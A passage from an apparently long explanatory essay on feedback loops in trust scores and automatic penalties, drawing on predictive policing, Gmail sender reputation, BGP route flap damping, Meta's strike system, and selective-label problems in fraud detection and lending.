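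This is decent evidence about the immediate effect of the maps, but it is little evidence about runaway feedback. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so arrests in a box did not raise that box's predicted risk. The link from policing to predictions, which drives the urn model, was largely missing. The two conditions also alternated by day within the same divisions, so any slow distortion of the crime records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests or crimes that depend on police discretion.

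It is better to use evidence that doesn't depend on someone watching for it. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, predicted serious offences partly because reports of them depend less on police being present. But such evidence has its own biases. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts that reported less of their crime received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. Similarly, a mail provider that relies on complaints would be too lenient towards senders whose recipients never complain.

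The simulation by Semsar and colleagues comes closer to testing the loop itself. They used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive program, with ordinary hot spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. One version of hot spot policing used the last month of records, and the other started with a year's worth. They ran 300 simulated days in eight settings. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, and in half of the settings residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

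All three methods had feedback problems. Inequality in how PredPol spread officers across neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version and three for the version with a longer history. Unlike in the urn model, the growth was not steady. When reported crime moved to a new area, the imbalance between Black and white neighbourhoods could shrink for a while before growing in the other direction. The groups affected also depended on the training data. PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it was trained on all crimes.

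The ranking of the methods changed during the simulation too. On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. By the last day, hot spot policing with the longer history was ahead in six. Someone choosing between two detectors after a short pilot could easily pick the one that does worse later.

Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and ignored any deterrent effect of patrols. Their results are stronger evidence that loops behave differently in different systems than they are of how large the effect would be in Baltimore. Operators of other inspection systems have less evidence to draw on. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that algorithms which choose facilities for inspection could keep returning to the same ones, and treats how to detect such loops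 as an open question.

### When the detector uses the score

A detector that takes the trust score as an input may flag an event from a distrusted account that it would allow from a trusted one. Gmail has worked partly this way for two decades. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Google used reputation to classify sending domains whose identity it could authenticate.

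*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary by the software engineer Tom Metro, describes a sender's reputation as a percentage, from 0 for a sender of pure spam to 100 for one that sent none. The reputation depended on how the filter had classified the sender's earlier messages and how often users had marked them as spam or not spam. Mail counted as spam if the sender's reputation was below a threshold of, say, 5 percent, and as legitimate if it was above, say, 80 percent. A statistical filter judged the messages in between.

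The filter's verdicts therefore affected the score, and the score determined later verdicts. Users' corrections were the main check on this, but Taylor noted that some users never logged in to the web page and so never classified anything. *The War Against Spam*, a later account from Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, adds that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder to report mistakes.

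Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is the share of a sender's recent messages that are not spam, and that a user's click overrides the filter's verdict on that message. A shop sends a newsletter that nearly everyone on its list wants. If it lands in the inbox, 2 percent of recipients report it as spam. If it lands in the spam folder, 2 percent of recipients find it and mark it as not spam.

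If the score starts above 80, every issue goes to the inbox and the score settles at 98. If it starts below 5, every issue goes to spam and the score settles at 2. The same newsletter can stay at either level indefinitely, and a week of junk sent from the shop's hijacked server could move it from 98 to 2. To get out of the lower level, the shop would need more than 5 percent of recipients to move its mail out of the spam folder, which few of them open.

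Metro reports that most senders in Taylor's charts scored either below 5 or above 80. This split could arise because most senders are clearly good or clearly bad, but the loop would also produce it, so the charts can't show how many good senders were stuck with low scores. The real system was more flexible than the simplified one, and Taylor and colleagues say that reputations could change very quickly in some circumstances.

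Parts of the loop still exist. In April 2026, Google's help page for bulk senders advised them to protect their reputation by not sending spam, and Google counted as spam both the messages Gmail flagged automatically and those recipients marked. Google also warned that the longer a high spam rate lasts, the more likely future messages are to go to spam. Gmail almost always rejects mail from a domain with the lowest rating or marks it as spam.

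According to the same help page, the spam rate that Google shows to senders counts only messages that reached the inbox and that the recipient then reported. Once Gmail sends most of a sender's mail to the spam folder, few people are left to report it, and the displayed rate can drop to zero while the sender's reputation is still poor. An operator would be wrong to take that zero as a sign that the sender has recovered or that the penalty has worked. Word to the Wise, a blog on email delivery, wrote in 2017 that people interact less even with wanted mail when it is in the bulk folder, which makes regaining a reputation difficult but possible.

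Operators can test for this loop with little effort by running the detector twice on each event in a stored sample, once with a low score and once with a neutral one, and counting how many verdicts change. They also need to hide derived inputs, such as past flags and access tiers, because the detector can reconstruct the score from them.

An account's history is real evidence, so a verdict that changes because of it isn't necessarily wrong. But the operator shouldn't count that history twice. In the example from the previous section, one flag puts the odds of abuse at 30 to 99, a 23 percent chance. Suppose the next event is twice as likely to come from an abusive account as from an honest one. The odds should rise to 60 to 99, or 38 percent. But if the detector flags the event because of the low score, and the operator multiplies the odds by the usual 30 for a flag, they become 900 to 99,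 or 90 percent.

The remedy is to have the detector produce two results. The first uses the account's trust score and decides what happens to the event. Only the second, which ignores that score, should change the account's standing.

### When the restriction changes conduct

A penalty can also make an account behave in ways the detector treats as suspicious. Pagan and colleagues give an example from lending. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes default more likely. If the customer defaults, the original prediction appears correct, and the bank cannot tell from its records that the higher rate contributed.

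In software, one penalty probably leads to more most often through retries. Suppose a restriction causes three of an honest user's requests to fail, and the user rewords each of them four times. That makes 12 extra requests, all on the subject that led to the restriction. If each has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the restriction causes an average of 0.6 extra flags. On its own, this loop dies out after an average of 2.5 flags, including the first.

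With the closer inspection described above also in place, each flag causes an average of 0.6 more flags through retries and 0.5 more through inspection, a combined gain of 1.1. Either loop would die out on its own, but together they keep growing until the account reaches the floor. An operator that tests each feature separately, perhaps because different teams own them, would approve both, so the final test should run with every link in place.

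Operators can first test for this loop before launching a system that serves AI agents or other automated clients. They can write a client that does only permitted work and handles errors as their own documentation recommends, then run it against a copy of the system with and without the restriction. If the client collects more flags with the restriction, the restriction is causing the extra flags. Often the simplest repair is to stop counting attempts that the system has already refused, unless an attempt shows something new, such as a different method of attack.

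People are harder to script, so the operator can instead compare accounts just above the gate's threshold with accounts just below it. These accounts have nearly the same records, so a jump in flags below the threshold suggests that the restriction caused the extra flags. But the operator may also inspect accounts below the threshold more closely, which would produce the same jump. Counting only flags from the uniform random sample separates the two effects.

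Some users respond to a restriction by leaving, which changes the mix of users who remain. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. When those speakers give up, the product has even less of their speech to learn from and gets worse for those who stay. If honest users with low scores leave while determined attackers persist, attackers will make up a growing share of the low-trust group. The operator may take this as proof that the scores were accurate all along, so it should track how many restricted accounts become inactive as well as how many offend again.

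### When old flags train the next detector

Many detectors learn from past cases labelled as abusive or honest. If the operator uses its own flags as labels, the next detector will learn to repeat the last one's mistakes. In the running example, where 23 percent of flags are right, the other 77 percent would label honest accounts as abusive.

Without a feedback loop, using only blocked accounts as examples of abuse is much safer. Under the rule of three flags in 12 weeks, 13 percent of those labels would be wrong. If each flag doubles the risk of the next, about half would be wrong. A loop in current penalties can therefore mislabel much of the training data for a later detector.

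This loop also affects accounts that have never been flagged. If the detector mistakes one company's backup script for data theft and nobody corrects the label, the next version may flag every customer who runs a similar script. A search for repeated penalties on the same account would miss these cases. The loop is also slow, because each cycle takes as long as the operator waits between training runs.

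User corrections are of limited help because, as Taylor and colleagues explain, Gmail's users only label the filter's errors. If nobody corrects a message, the filter may have judged it correctly, or users may not have bothered to report the mistake. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new type of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as examples of good mail. Taylor and colleagues consider the problem worse for messages in the spam folder, because few users check it. Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages and reduce these labeling errors.

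According to Pagan and colleagues, there is no loop of this kind if each case enters the training data in the same way whatever the system decided. A lender does not meet this condition because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. A trust system does not meet it if its flags are used as training labels, or if blocking an account prevents the operator from seeing what the account would have done.

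An operator can measure this effect by having people label a random sample of events without seeing the score, the flag or any earlier verdict. It can then train two detectors that differ only in their labels, one on its usual labels and one on the independent ones, and compare their false positive rates on a separate set of independently labelled events. If the first detector flags more honest conduct, the old errors are carrying over, especially if the extra flags fall on the kinds of conduct that earlier versions wrongly flagged. The operator should repeat the comparison after several rounds of training, because an error that is small after one round may be large after five.

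Penalised parties learn from each penalty what the detector catches, and those who mean harm have the most reason to change their methods. The operator should therefore remeasure the catch rate regularly and give each flag less weight as that rate falls.

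## Setting decay, thresholds and limits

An operator that finds a loop can't always remove it, because closer inspection and retries often happen for good reasons. It can still damp the loop by choosing settings that keep one penalty from growing into many. Internet routing has the longest public record of such settings. Routers have applied automatic, fading penalties to unstable routes since 1995, and the original default settings could cut off a network for up to an hour after one brief fault.

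### How route flap damping works

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Traffic between two of them follows a route, a chain of networks ending at the destination. Where networks meet, machines called routers exchange messages about routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router announces a route when it can reach a prefix (a block of internet addresses) and withdraws the route when it no longer can.

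A faulty link can make the same route disappear and return many times an hour, which engineers call flapping. Each change forces routers elsewhere to recalculate, and in the early 1990s many of them couldn't keep up. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues recount in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (2013) that overloaded routers dropped traffic or failed to process other updates, which caused more instability and sometimes repeated crashes.

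Damping lets a router ignore a route that keeps changing. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan set out the method in an internet standard, *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998). With the default settings of Cisco, a large router maker, it works as follows:

1. For each prefix, the router keeps a separate penalty total for each neighbour that announces a route to it.
2. A withdrawal adds 1,000 to the total. A change in the route's details, such as the networks it passes through, adds 500.
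3. Between changes, the total halves every 15 minutes.
4. When the total passes 2,000, the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route.
5. When the total falls below 750, the restore threshold, the router uses the route again.

The prefix is like an account, each change is like a flag, and suppression is like a gate. A high total is bad, unlike a high trust score.

The time a suppressed route takes to recover follows from the decay. Let P be the current total, R the restore threshold and h the half-life. After a time t without further changes, the total is P × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives

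t = h × log₂(P/R),

where log₂(P/R) is the number of halvings that bring P down to R. From 2,000 to 750 takes 1.42 halvings, so with a half-life of 15 minutes the route returns after 21 minutes. Three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the total to 2,743 and the recovery time to 28 minutes. Doubling the total adds only one half-life, so even a total of 12,000 falls to 750 within an hour. The route must stay quiet during that time, however. The router keeps adding penalties while it suppresses a route, so each new change postpones the route's return.

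### One fault counted four times

The rule assumes that each message about a route reports a new fault. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. Their main example has five networks, numbered 1 to 5, that all link to one another. Network 1 connects to the destination. A sixth network, X, links only to network 5. The trouble starts with one failure:

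1. Network 1 loses its link to the destination and withdraws its route.
2. Network 5 still has routes on file that networks 2, 3 and 4 announced earlier. These also run through network 1 and no longer work, but the withdrawal doesn't say so. Network 5 switches to the route through network 2 and announces it to X.
3. The other networks are trying detours through each other in the same way. As each detour fails, network 5 switches to a longer one, and it announces two more routes to X over the next minute.
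4. Network 5 runs out of detours and withdraws the route.

X has now received three changes of route and one withdrawal. Its total is 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500, minus a little decay, so it suppresses the route. If network 1 repairs its link a minute later, X will still reject the route, even though X has no other way to reach the destination. By the recovery formula, a total of 2,500 takes 26 minutes to fall to 750. Operators had recommended that routers not suppress a route before its fourth change, but that didn't help because X had counted four.

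In simulations with larger groups of networks, the route stayed unavailable for up to an hour after the link came back, compared with under 30 seconds without damping. Mao and colleagues also simulated a small piece of the real internet, where a single failure and repair led to suppression in 11 of 50 runs. The effect didn't always grow with the number of detours. In one artificial layout, it almost disappeared beyond twelve networks because the messages no longer arrived in the order that caused it.

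How often this happened in practice is less certain. In one day of routing records from January 2002, Mao and colleagues found 8,533 sequences that could have triggered a false suppression, but the records don't show how many did. Each sequence had at least four routes, each longer than the last, followed by a withdrawal. Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002), in *Route flap damping*, withdrew and announced a test prefix at known times and confirmed that the effect occurs on the live internet.

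Measuring loop gain would not have revealed this problem, since the suppression didn't cause the extra changes. X counted the extra changes from one fault as separate offences, and a well-connected network produces more of them. A trust system can make the same mistake if a gateway, a tool and a monitor each log the same failed request by an AI agent, and each log entry carries a penalty.

Mao and colleagues proposed selective damping as a remedy. Each announcement would carry the sender's preference for the route, and the receiver would add a penalty only when that preference reversed direction. This separates a flapping route, which alternates between better and worse, from a network that is running out of options and moves steadily from better routes to worse ones. In simulations, the method removed the false suppressions, and a router needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a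 route that really was flapping. But senders must attach new information to their messages. A trust system under one operator's control can do this more easily, by giving each original request an identifier and applying at most one penalty per identifier.

### Raising the threshold

Network operators chose a cruder repair. First, many of them turned damping off. RIPE, a forum for network operators centred on Europe, advised this in 2006 in Smith and Panigl's *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route-flap Damping*, on the grounds that the default settings could do more harm than good. Then Pelsser, Bush and colleagues measured a week of real traffic and found that 3 percent of prefixes caused 36 percent of the messages at one router. A much higher threshold could single out those prefixes and leave the rest alone. Their internet standard *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (2014),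 also known as RFC 7196, gives the results:

| Suppress threshold | Prefixes suppressed during the week | Share of all prefixes | Update traffic remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.42% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 93% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares nine in ten suppressed prefixes and keeps about two fifths of the reduction in traffic. At 12,000, suppressing only 720 prefixes still removes 11 percent of the traffic. Bush and colleagues, drawing on the same research, report nearly the same reductions in traffic but somewhat higher shares of suppressed prefixes, 2.1 percent at 6,000 and 0.63 percent at 12,000. The exact number of prefixes spared is therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures the share suppressed falls steeply as the threshold rises.

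Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. These thresholds can conflict with another setting. Routers limit how long a suppression can last, usually to 60 minutes, by putting a ceiling on the total. If M is the longest suppression allowed, the ceiling is

R × 2^(M/h).

The formula as printed in the 1998 standard has a misplaced bracket. With the default settings, the ceiling is 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000, so no total can pass a threshold of 12,000. An operator who copied the cautious recommendation and changed nothing else could switch damping off without noticing. The 2014 standard requires router makers to raise the built-in maximum to at least 50,000, but by this formula the operator must also allow longer suppressions to raise the ceiling.

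The standard also suggests an optional test mode, "Calculate But Do Not Damp", in which a router computes all its totals without suppressing anything. An operator can use this shadow mode to draw up a table like the one above from its own traffic and see whom a threshold would restrict first, before anyone loses a connection. Because nobody is restricted, shadow mode can't show how those users would react, so it will miss feedback loops that involve retries.

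Pelsser and colleagues warn that an attacker can fake instability to get a victim's prefix suppressed. They expect higher thresholds to reduce this risk slightly. Three fake withdrawals in quick succession are enough to pass a threshold of 2,000, and seven are enough to pass 6,000, so a higher threshold makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it.

### What operators did with the advice

For years nobody knew how many networks used damping. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, measured this from outside the networks. They announced and withdrew test prefixes in bursts, with 1 to 15 minutes between changes, and looked for routes that vanished during a burst and came back some time after it ended. They then identified the networks responsible by statistical analysis of the affected routes.

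At least 9.1 percent of the measured networks used damping. When Gray and colleagues compared their results with replies from 75 operators, they found no false positives, but they had missed 13 percent of the networks that used damping. The method couldn't detect networks that damp only their customers' routes, so the true share is probably higher. Of nearly 50 operators who gave feedback, about 60 percent tended to use the router makers' default settings, despite years of warnings against them in the standards.

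One reason is that the 2014 standard advised router makers not to change their defaults, to avoid disrupting existing configurations. This protected operators who relied on the old behaviour, but it left harmful settings in place for those who had never read the advice. In March 2026, Randy Bush told a network operators' mailing list that about 9 percent of networks still used damping with the old settings. He cited the 2020 study, but its 9 percent covers damping with any settings, so his figure is dated and too high for the old settings alone.

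Meanwhile, update traffic had grown about tenfold, Mosig, Bush and colleagues report in *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations* (2021). To test whether the recommended thresholds still worked, they ran a week of stored updates from 25 networks in June 2020 through a software copy of the rule. At a threshold of 2,000, at least one of those networks would have suppressed 29 percent of prefixes in the older IPv4 address system and 37 percent in the newer IPv6. At 6,000, the rule suppressed far fewer prefixes but still caught most of the busiest 3 percent.

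When changes are frequent and steady, doubling them roughly doubles the total penalty, and only the recovery time grows slowly. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support Mosig's argument, in *Should You Update Your Route Flap Damping Parameters?*, that the recommended thresholds should last. He reasons that, with exponential decay, only exponential growth in normal updates would make them unusable. The thresholds more likely remained usable because a small group of prefixes still caused much of the update traffic, with 3 percent of IPv4 prefixes accounting for 54 percent of updates in 2020. An operator whose ordinary users become twice as active should therefore check its thresholds again.

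### Choosing settings for a trust score

Routers count in minutes, but the same calculations work for accounts. Take the detector from earlier sections, which each week flags 2 percent of honest accounts and 60 percent of abusive ones. Suppose each flag adds 100 points to a penalty total with a half-life of four weeks. If f is the weekly chance of a flag, the long-run average total is

100f/(1 − 2^(−1/4)).

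This is about 13 points for honest accounts and 377 for abusive ones. A suppress threshold of 250 is well between the two. To exceed it, an honest account would need false flags in three successive weeks, or at least four over a somewhat longer period. If errors are independent, fewer than ten of the 9,900 honest accounts would exceed it in a year.

The half-life must be long enough for repeated offences to add up. With a half-life of one week, even an account flagged every week could never exceed 200 points, and the threshold would be useless. With a half-life of 26 weeks, an account at 300 points would need 41 weeks to fall to 100. Villamizar and colleagues advise a half-life considerably longer than the time between the offences the system should catch. They chose exponential decay partly because it needs little storage and computation. The system stores only a total and the time of the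 last update, and one multiplication brings the total up to date however long the gap.

Operators should be able to remove a penalty without waiting for it to decay. Villamizar and colleagues want them to clear the accumulated penalty by hand once they have credible assurance that the fault has been fixed.

Separate thresholds for losing and regaining access keep the gate from switching back and forth. If both thresholds were 250 points, an account at 255 would regain access within a day and lose it again at the next flag. With a restore threshold of 100, the account has to go more than five weeks without a flag to regain access. AWS's five-point gap between the requirements for entering a tier and staying in it serves the same purpose, and some trust systems for AI tools also impose a waiting period before an account moves up a level. The gap between thresholds also sets the shortest possible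 suppression. When a network operator raises the suppress threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 and leaves the restore threshold at 750, fewer routes lose service, but the minimum recovery time rises from 21 minutes to 45.

A ceiling on points limits the penalty from a single very bad day. A broken script that draws 50 flags in a day would add 5,000 points, and the account would take nearly 23 weeks to recover. If the operator wants nobody to wait more than 12 weeks after their last offence, the ceiling formula gives 100 × 2^(12/4) = 800 points. An account already at the ceiling gains no points from another offence, but its 12 weeks start again.

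Limiting the number of penalties per period takes effect before the total has grown. Routers already do something similar by default, waiting 30 seconds before announcing another change to the same route, which merges several changes into one message. When Mao and colleagues shortened this wait to 5 seconds in their simulated piece of the internet, the number of runs with a false suppression rose from 11 to 26 out of 50.

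If the trust system in the example applied at most one penalty a week, the broken script would add 100 points to the account instead of 5,000. No account could exceed 629 points, even when retries and closer inspection together produced a loop gain of 1.1. The loop could still push an honest account over 250, but that would take at least three weeks, during which a reviewer might notice. The limit should apply only to lasting penalties. The operator still needs to block harmful requests as they arrive, and to record all 50 flags in case they turn out to be 50 separate offences.

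A gate can also restrict access in steps, and its thresholds can depend on what the account stands to lose. Villamizar and colleagues suggest suppressing a route less readily if there is no alternative to it. Many operators are also more lenient with large blocks of addresses, because suppressing one cuts off more computers. Small organisations with small blocks have objected to this, and small customers are likely to object if a trust system is more lenient with its largest customers.

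### Meta's change to its strike system

In 2023, Meta made Facebook's penalties more gradual. The old system moved quickly to long restrictions, such as a 30-day block on posting, which users called "Facebook jail". The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's content decisions, had long raised concerns that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque, and it welcomed the change. Bickert gave the example of a user who jokes about coming to kidnap a friend for dinner and gets a strike for threatening violence.

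Under Meta's 2024 rules for most violations, the first strike brings a warning, and the second to sixth temporarily limit specific features, such as posting in groups. The seventh blocks the user from creating any content for 1 day, the eighth for 3 days, the ninth for 7, and the tenth and each later one for 30. If Meta finds that a post broke no rule, it restores the post and removes the strike and the restriction.

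Meta's 2025 rules on counting strikes also include a form of decay and a form of limit per period. A strike expires after a year, and several posts removed at once may count as a single strike. An expiry date is easier to explain to users than a half-life. But a strike counts in full until it expires, so a user's standing can improve sharply overnight with no change in conduct.

It is hard to tell whether the reform worked, because Bickert's announcement supported it with analysis done before the change. That analysis found a low rate of repeat violations among users with few strikes, and that heavier penalties work better from the seventh strike. Bickert expected the reform to have no material effect on how common violating content was, because Meta would still remove the same posts. If that was right, the old blocks had burdened users with little benefit to anyone else.

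Later rules make the steps less clear. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, states that after five strikes a user may receive additional 30-day restrictions or lose the account, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. Under the 2024 rules, a sixth ordinary strike only limits some features. Meta may have tightened its policy, or the 2025 wording may be meant for unusually serious cases. Either way, a user with five strikes can't easily work out the penalty for the next one, which was one of the original complaints.

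### What damping costs, and whether to use a score at all

Damping gives real offenders more time. A route that goes down once a minute passes a threshold of 2,000 on its third withdrawal, 6,000 on its seventh and 12,000 on its seventeenth. In the trust-score example, the average total of an abusive account doesn't pass 250 until the seventh week. That delay is acceptable for spam, but urgent cases need a temporary hold that takes effect regardless of the total.

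Offenders can also pace themselves. If each offence costs p points and an offender waits a time T between offences, the total never rises above

p/(1 − 2^(−T/h)).

With the default settings, the penalty on a route withdrawn every 15 minutes never passes 2,000. In *Route Flap Damping in the Wild?!*, Mosig puts the limit for a Cisco router at one change about every 8 minutes, which is consistent because Cisco penalises withdrawals but not the announcements between them. Raising the threshold to 6,000 allows a withdrawal every 4 minutes without suppression, and raising it to 12,000 allows one about every 2 minutes.

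Keeping the settings secret offers little protection. Gray and colleagues could estimate from outside how fast a route had to flap before other networks suppressed it, and an attacker could use the same method. Secrecy also hinders troubleshooting, since Villamizar and colleagues found that publishing the settings was highly beneficial for tracing connection problems.

A better defence is to keep two totals for each account, as Villamizar and colleagues suggest for routes. One decays quickly and has a low threshold, to catch bursts. The other decays slowly and has a higher threshold, to catch persistent offenders. For example, a slow total with a half-life of one day and a threshold of 30,000 would eventually catch any route that goes down more than about 20 times a day at regular intervals. An offender could still stay below both thresholds, but only by offending much less often.

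A more basic objection is that operators would do better with fixed permissions that ignore an account's record. These can't produce a feedback loop, and a rival can't reduce them by faking offences. RIPE's 2006 advice supports this view, because operators with years of experience with automatic penalties concluded that no penalties were better than the ones they had.

Villamizar and colleagues considered having routers wait a fixed time before passing on any change. To stop flapping, the wait would have to last from tens of minutes to hours, and it would also delay every healthy route. A penalty total mostly delays the routes that cause the trouble. They recommended combining a short fixed wait for all routes with longer suppression for the unstable ones.

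Whether a score is worth using therefore depends on how concentrated the trouble is. In routing, a few prefixes cause a large share of it, so a high threshold removes a useful amount while sparing nearly all the others. If many accounts each commit a little abuse, or if honest specialists are flagged as often as attackers, no threshold will separate abusive accounts from honest ones well, and fixed permissions are safer. An operator can test this in shadow mode by measuring how many accounts each threshold would restrict and how much abuse would remain.

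Even where a score works well, fixed limits should cap the permissions an AI agent can earn through it. If the agent's job never requires it to delete a database, no record of good conduct should earn it permission to do so.

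## Keeping evidence on accounts that have been blocked

When a fraudulent card payment goes through, the shop usually finds out later, because the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback). A blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the only evidence about it is the fraud detector's own decision.

A blocked account can't commit further offences, so a wrongful block looks just as successful as a justified one. The operator can't count its false positives, so it can't tell whether its thresholds and half-lives are right.

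Blocking can leave more cases with unknown outcomes than with known ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud detector for eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments whose outcomes were unknown.

Missing outcomes also harm later detectors, even if nobody uses old flags as training labels. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes retraining a model a year after the first one went live. The new model used the same features, method and amount of data but did much worse. The first model had been blocking the payments it scored as riskiest, so the new one had few of them to learn from.

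### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a bank that profits if borrowers repay at least 70 percent of its loans. The bank first lends only to people above a certain credit score, then trains a model on the results. When that cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however many loans it learned from.

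Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a rule that starts out too strict may never loosen. Suppose a detector allows only the accounts it rates safest, and all of them turn out to be honest. The honest accounts it blocked never enter the data, so the data contain none of the detector's mistakes, and a training method that changes the rule only in response to mistakes will leave it unchanged.

Other systems have the opposite gap and learn only about the cases they flag. An insurer, for example, learns the truth only about the claims it investigates, usually those with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In simulations, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found that this practice can leave the model permanently wrong. Choosing claims at random, but giving those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection, appeared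 to fix the problem. A platform whose reviewers look only at flagged accounts has the same gap, because it can count its false positives but not the abuse it misses.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while another releases 70. To test an algorithm, the researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest, and compares the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 skipped their hearings, its selection was better than the strict judge's.

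Contraction does not require guessing missing outcomes, but it provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. An operator could use it to compare human reviewers who receive cases at random. It is of little use for a single detector that applies the same threshold to everyone.

### Reject inference

Lenders have the same problem with the loan applicants they turn down. They use "reject inference" to estimate how those applicants would have behaved. How well it works depends on why the outcomes are missing. If the lender decided only on facts in its records, the outcomes are what statisticians call "missing at random", and the lender can learn something from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If staff also turned people down for reasons that nobody recorded, two applicants who look identical in the data may differ in a way that matters.

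Even complete records don't help a lender learn about a kind of applicant it never accepts, because it has no outcomes for similar applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the records omit nothing relevant.

The best test of reject inference comes from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 percent of these loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo had approved normally. Monedo's screening worked, but if it accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants, as it had in the past, these figures imply that roughly 16 to 27 percent of those it rejected would have repaid.

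Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with different treatments of the rejected applicants and tested each on the random loans. The table shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would have accepted.

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Model the acceptance decision and the outcome together (Heckman) | 23.8% |
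| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Label a small, carefully chosen set of them | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad amounts to training on the lender's own decisions, and it performed much worse than leaving those applicants out. The most careful method was less than two percentage points better than leaving them out.

Reject inference was more useful for estimating how well a model would perform. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model tested on previously accepted applicants appeared to accept only about 1 percent bad loans, but the true figure was about 21 percent. Adding rejected applicants to the test, with estimated outcomes, roughly halved the error. On the Monedo data, the same method reduced the typical error in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. An operator that can't release anyone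 should therefore at least include blocked accounts, with estimated outcomes, when it evaluates a detector.

At eBay, Qu and colleagues used a language model to write the reward rule for training a fraud detector. The rule rewards the detector for catching fraud among payments with known outcomes and, among payments that had been blocked, for blocking those that a newer risk model scores as dangerous. In a four-month test with detectors set to catch 80 percent of fraud by value, 55.2 percent of the money that the new detector blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4 percent for a detector trained only on known outcomes. When set to catch 90 percent of fraud, the new detector did better over the whole period but worse in three of the four individual months.

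These gains don't show that the detector got better at judging the payments eBay used to block. The test relied on chargebacks, which blocked payments can't produce. Kozodoi and colleagues found that testing reject inference only on accepted cases gives misleading results. The training also treats the newer model's score as evidence about blocked payments, so it can't show where that score is wrong.

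Others have tried to estimate the share of wrongful blocks directly. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, matched each blocked payment with the 10 allowed payments closest to it in predicted risk and assumed that their average fraud rate applied to it. On public card data with a mock blocking rule, the estimate was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mock rule used only four features, which probably left more similar payments among those allowed than a good detector would. In simulations where the risk model had the wrong mathematical form, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about three quarters of the time.

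*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when such estimates can be exact. The records must show why some cases got through and others didn't, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting through. Otherwise the data may support only a range of possible values. An operator can meet both conditions by releasing some blocked cases at random.

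### Releasing a random share

Stripe did this for card payments. The method has five steps:

1. The detector scores each case as usual, and the operator records what it would have done.
2. For each case that it would block, the operator draws a random number and releases the case with a known probability.
3. The operator records that probability along with the decision.
4. The operator waits for an outcome that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a chargeback.
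5. In every later calculation, each released case counts as one divided by its chance of release.

Manapat illustrates this with a million payments. The detector would block the 100,000 that score above 50, but Stripe releases 5 percent of them, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were legitimate. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The detector catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent.

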